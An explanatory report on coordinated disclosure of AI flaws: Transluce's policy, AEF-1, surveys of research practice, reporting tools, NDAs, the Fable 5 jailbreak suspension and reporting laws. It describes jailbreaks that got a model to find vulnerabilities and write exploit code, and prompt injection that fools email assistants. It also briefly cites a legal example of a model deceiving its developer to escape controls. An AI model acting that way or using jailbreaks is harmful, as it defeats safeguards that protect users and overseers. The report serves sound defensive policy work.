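Coordinated disclosure is even harder for open-weight models, because there may be nobody to coordinate with. The organisation that released a model may have stopped maintaining it, and thousands of people may be running copies. Lent and colleagues still advise researchers to make their best effort, for example by emailing the model's creators or opening an issue on the platform that hosts it. But such issues are normally visible to everyone, so opening one more or less publishes the weakness.

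#### Many developers at once

If many companies share a structural weakness, the finder has to choose between telling only some of them, which leaves the others' customers exposed, and telling all of them, which makes a leak more likely. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking the secret during the embargo, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 20 companies would be:

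1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

The 2% is invented, but the total rises quickly for any plausible figure. The companies also have to agree on a date, and the slowest has reason to ask for more time even after the fastest has protected its customers.

Lent and colleagues point out that AI research rewards testing an attack on as many models as possible, but disclosure depends on personal communication with each organisation, which nobody can automate in the same way. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a separate disclosure process for machine learning that covers algorithmic flaws as well as security vulnerabilities.

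### Transluce's policy

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that takes account of missing patches. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Transluce generally warns developers before it publishes a security vulnerability, but decides case by case whether to warn them about a behavioural flaw.

To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness has to be reproducible and meet three conditions:

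- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Most conventional software vulnerabilities qualify. Transluce also includes a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and others that expose dangerous cyber or biological capabilities.

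Behavioural flaws cover most other problems in how a model acts, such as flattering users, manipulating them or responding badly to someone in a mental health crisis. Before deciding whether to warn the developer, Transluce considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the embargo, and whether secrecy would make the public safer in the meantime. It may publish straight away if the news would help people choose a safer product and do little to help attackers.

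#### The 60-day limit

When Transluce reports a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, it generally publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also tell other companies whose systems could have the same vulnerability. The 60-day limit is a little longer than CERT/CC's default and at the lower end of the 60 to 90 days' notice that Lent and colleagues recommend.

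The forbidden folder in the email assistant would be a straightforward security vulnerability, and the assistant's maker would get up to 60 days' notice. The assistant's tendency to confuse messages with requests would not meet the condition that a fix be feasible, so Transluce could publish it without notice. That seems right because the weakness is already well known.

Universal jailbreaks are harder to classify because a developer can often block one without removing its cause. Transluce includes them, which makes sense only if the "fix" in its definition means a fix for the particular jailbreak. An analyst who has found the underlying cause but no particular jailbreak would have to use the case-by-case test.

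#### The exceptions

Transluce allows five exceptions. It may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone produce a chemical weapon. This applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch, where a longer embargo would achieve nothing. Transluce may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

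Transluce may withhold some of its attack examples to protect the integrity of its evaluations, and use them later to check a fix. It may also remove personal information it came across during testing.

The exception for uncooperative developers is more contentious. Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers decently. But publishing a serious vulnerability without warning would also expose the company's customers, who may never have heard of its disclosure policy. The exception is easier to justify for a weakness that the company was unlikely to fix anyway.

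The last exception covers binding agreements. A developer that gives Transluce privileged access may require it to sign a confidentiality agreement that overrides the policy. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows, but outsiders may still hear less about evaluations that relied on privileged access.

#### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. Under its requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include Transluce, METR, RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

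SecureBio says that when it applies the standard, it shows developers its reports before publication. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds biologically dangerous material, and it tells readers whether any redactions affect its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to prevent its findings from being quoted out of context.

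Early evaluators had far less freedom to disclose their findings. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, all under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and for this and other reasons it did not want the work called an audit. AEF-1 is a clear improvement for evaluators who adopt it, but it does not bind an independent researcher who finds a weakness.

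### What researchers do in practice

Of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues reviewed, 60 date from 2019 to 2023 and the rest from 2024. Forty-one contained no discussion of ethics, and none of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure. Usable code was missing for 36%, sometimes because a link was broken or led to an empty repository.

The absence of coordinated disclosure was probably less serious than it looks. In many of the papers, researchers attacked small models they had trained themselves, or old ones such as Google's BERT, so a warning might have achieved little. Researchers may also have contacted a company without mentioning it in the paper. But the papers on newer proprietary models reported no disclosure either.

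Lent and colleagues regard it as a failing when researchers don't publish their code, because defenders, who have less time than attackers, must rebuild an attack before they can test against it. The opposite worry is that published code helps criminals. Lent and colleagues accept that withholding code is sometimes right, and ask researchers to explain the decision in the paper.

#### Newer evidence

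*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these papers, 68% included an ethics statement. Researchers acknowledged in 57% of the papers that someone could misuse the work, but reported a concrete measure to prevent this in only 15%.

Most of the precautions applied only during the experiment. In 91% of the papers, researchers described measures such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its commands. These measures prevent damage in the laboratory, but not once someone else has a copy of the agent. Researchers had publicly released the code for 39% of the papers, and another 11% included the offensive prompts without the full code.

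Disclosure varied with what the researchers had found. The one paper that reported a new software vulnerability also reported telling the vendor. Nine papers described getting past a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. In three others, researchers had contacted a provider about dangerous capabilities. One vulnerability is too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is plausible because researchers are used to reporting software flaws and have much less experience of anyone wanting to hear about jailbreaks.

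These figures do not show whether practice has improved since Lent and colleagues' survey. A larger share of the newer papers discuss ethics, but they come from a different field and concern a more obviously dangerous kind of tool. Computer security as a whole is not a reliable benchmark either. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, but many of the others will have found nothing to disclose.

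The change in the rules is clearer than any change in practice. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six major security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that fail to comply. USENIX Security requires researchers to describe their mitigations or list the risks they left unmitigated. Several conferences also require coordinated disclosure if a paper reports a vulnerability. Most of the 54 papers predate these rules, so repeating the study in two years would be much more informative.

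### Getting a report to the right people

Researchers who want to report a weakness often have nowhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no disclosure channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies.

Companies were also more willing to accept reports of some weaknesses than others. Their policies covered prompt injection 71% of the time, jailbreaks 27% of the time, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, 17% of the time. Piao and colleagues classify 17% of the companies as proactive because they explain which AI reports they accept. The rest say nothing about AI weaknesses, reject reports of them, or have no reporting channel.

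*FLARE-AI*, the 2026 proposal that supplied several definitions used here, is also a working tool for sending reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. They designed the tool to address five problems they identified.

| Problem | What the researchers found | FLARE-AI's response |
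|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them | A sortable list of 15 reporting systems |
| Scope and categories differ | Some systems take only incidents, others only vulnerabilities | It accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents |
| Forms collect different information | The number of fields runs from 7 to 53 | Six required fields and up to 30 in all |
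| Recipients rarely share reports | There was little evidence of developers passing reports to competitors | One report can go to many recipients |
| Guidance on illegal material is poor | Few systems warn that merely possessing some evidence can be a crime | It directs reports of child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities |

Suppose a researcher finds that the same planted message fools email assistants from three companies. In a reporting tool, the researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. The tool uses the products the researcher names to suggest recipients, which may include developers, security agencies and public databases. The researcher picks from the list, and the tool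 sends each one chosen the same report in a format their software can read.

FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, and a researcher can download one and send it manually. This reduces the risk that someone will steal a central collection of unfixed weaknesses, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains wherever reports accumulate.

The tool helps more with where to send a report than with when to publish it. If a report goes to ten developers, somebody still has to get them to agree on a publication date, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC is better placed to do that than a form. Of the forms surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to. Recipients consider this information critical for setting priorities. Longpre and colleagues have tested prototypes with security researchers, but have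 not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Non-disclosure agreements and safe harbour

Some developers accept jailbreak reports only from researchers who agree to keep them confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bug bounty programmes, but researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which bar researchers from disclosing vulnerabilities "(even resolved ones)" without the company's consent, and OpenAI's, which cover all prompts, findings and communications.

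Their main objection is that these agreements have no end date. An ordinary embargo expires after a few months, and the finder can usually warn other affected companies in the meantime. The NDAs leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Governments and the public may never learn how often researchers succeed or how quickly the developer responds. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

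Developers have a good reason for some confidentiality. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the company can block it, somebody may use it to get help with a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would still let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Transluce and SecureBio also withhold dangerous details, even though they have no model of their own whose flaws could embarrass them. Structural weaknesses add another reason, because a detailed account of a blocked jailbreak may help someone find a related one that still works.

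None of this justifies hiding whether a jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a reasonable period has passed, and to tell governments and other affected developers at any time. They also want developers to publish the criteria they use to grade reports, and independent experts to hear appeals. In the longer run, they would like a third-party clearinghouse to receive reports, notify all affected developers at once and publish statistics.

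Anthropic's public channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much closer to this. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel does not pay, although Anthropic has argued that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

#### Legal protection for researchers

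A researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach of the developer's terms, because looking for harmful outputs usually violates them. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against people who test in good faith. Many software companies offer one as part of their disclosure programmes, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) called on developers to protect independent researchers. It announced a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields.

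The law offers researchers limited reassurance. Lent and colleagues note that the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers. The guidance covers only prosecution, so the research may still be unlawful, and a company can still close a researcher's account or sue.

#### The OpenAI dismissals

An AI developer's employees know more about its systems' weaknesses than outsiders do, but are less free to discuss them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

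The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

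Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had. Either way, a company that works with an outside evaluator needs to specify in advance what its staff may tell the evaluator.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to a commercial model. Most of the public details come from Anthropic, which had a large financial interest in restoring access.

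Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the testing before launch. Over several weeks, the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected that someone eventually would, and warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

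Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had to infer which report had prompted the order.

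#### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak of Fable 5 gave attackers almost nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it concluded that the jailbreak had unblocked only requests within this margin.

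Comparing the jailbreak with what other models can do is the right way to measure uplift, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself. Anthropic did get some outside support from Moussouris, to whom it had shown Amazon's report. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Moussouris also explains that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

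Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. This is a strong argument against recalling a model over any jailbreak, however narrow, but it does not show that the government applied such a low standard, since the letter did not specify a standard.

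#### The return

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the fix for a weakness that the company considers minor disrupts ordinary users' work. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

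The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing. It also began drafting the severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

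Anthropic does not explain how Amazon's report reached the government. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, the developer would have had time to reproduce the finding and compare it with other models before anyone acted. The comparison took about two weeks, well within a 45-day embargo. A government that believes an attack is imminent cannot always wait that long, but it can show the developer its evidence when it issues the order.

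The case could also make researchers less willing to report weaknesses. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak now has to consider that millions of people might lose access to a product if they report it, and developers have one more reason to prefer NDAs. An agreed measure of severity would help with both problems, provided governments use it too.

### What the law requires

Current laws mainly require reports of things that have already happened. The table compares four of them.

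| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | Depends on severity |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a first warning |

The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* is the source for the deadlines in the two American laws. Both laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, so the maker of an email assistant built on someone else's model would normally fall outside them. SB 53 also counts some events without injury as incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. But an incident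 has to have happened, so a weakness that an analyst has only described on paper does not count.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident likewise depends on harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that develop general-purpose models and sign the voluntary code must report incidents affecting critical infrastructure within two days. They must also document how they identified, analysed and reduced risks, and keep records for at least ten years. A regulator could therefore learn about an unexploited weakness from a company's risk analysis, even though the weakness would not trigger an incident report.

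The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, comes closest to requiring disclosure of unexploited weaknesses. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities when they learn that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. From December 2027, they will also need a policy on coordinated disclosure and will have to tell suppliers about vulnerabilities they find in those suppliers' components, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The maker of an email assistant might then have to report a weakness in its licensed model to the model's developer.

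Manufacturers will have to tell the public about a vulnerability after they release a security update that fixes it. This rule works for the forbidden folder. A structural vulnerability may never get such an update, so on a literal reading its manufacturer might never have to publish anything.

Technical standards go further than these laws in some respects. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* describes ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that calls for coordinated disclosure and for security testing before an AI system is released. The standard is not a law, but a customer could write it into a contract and require the email assistant's maker to disclose known weaknesses before anyone exploits them.
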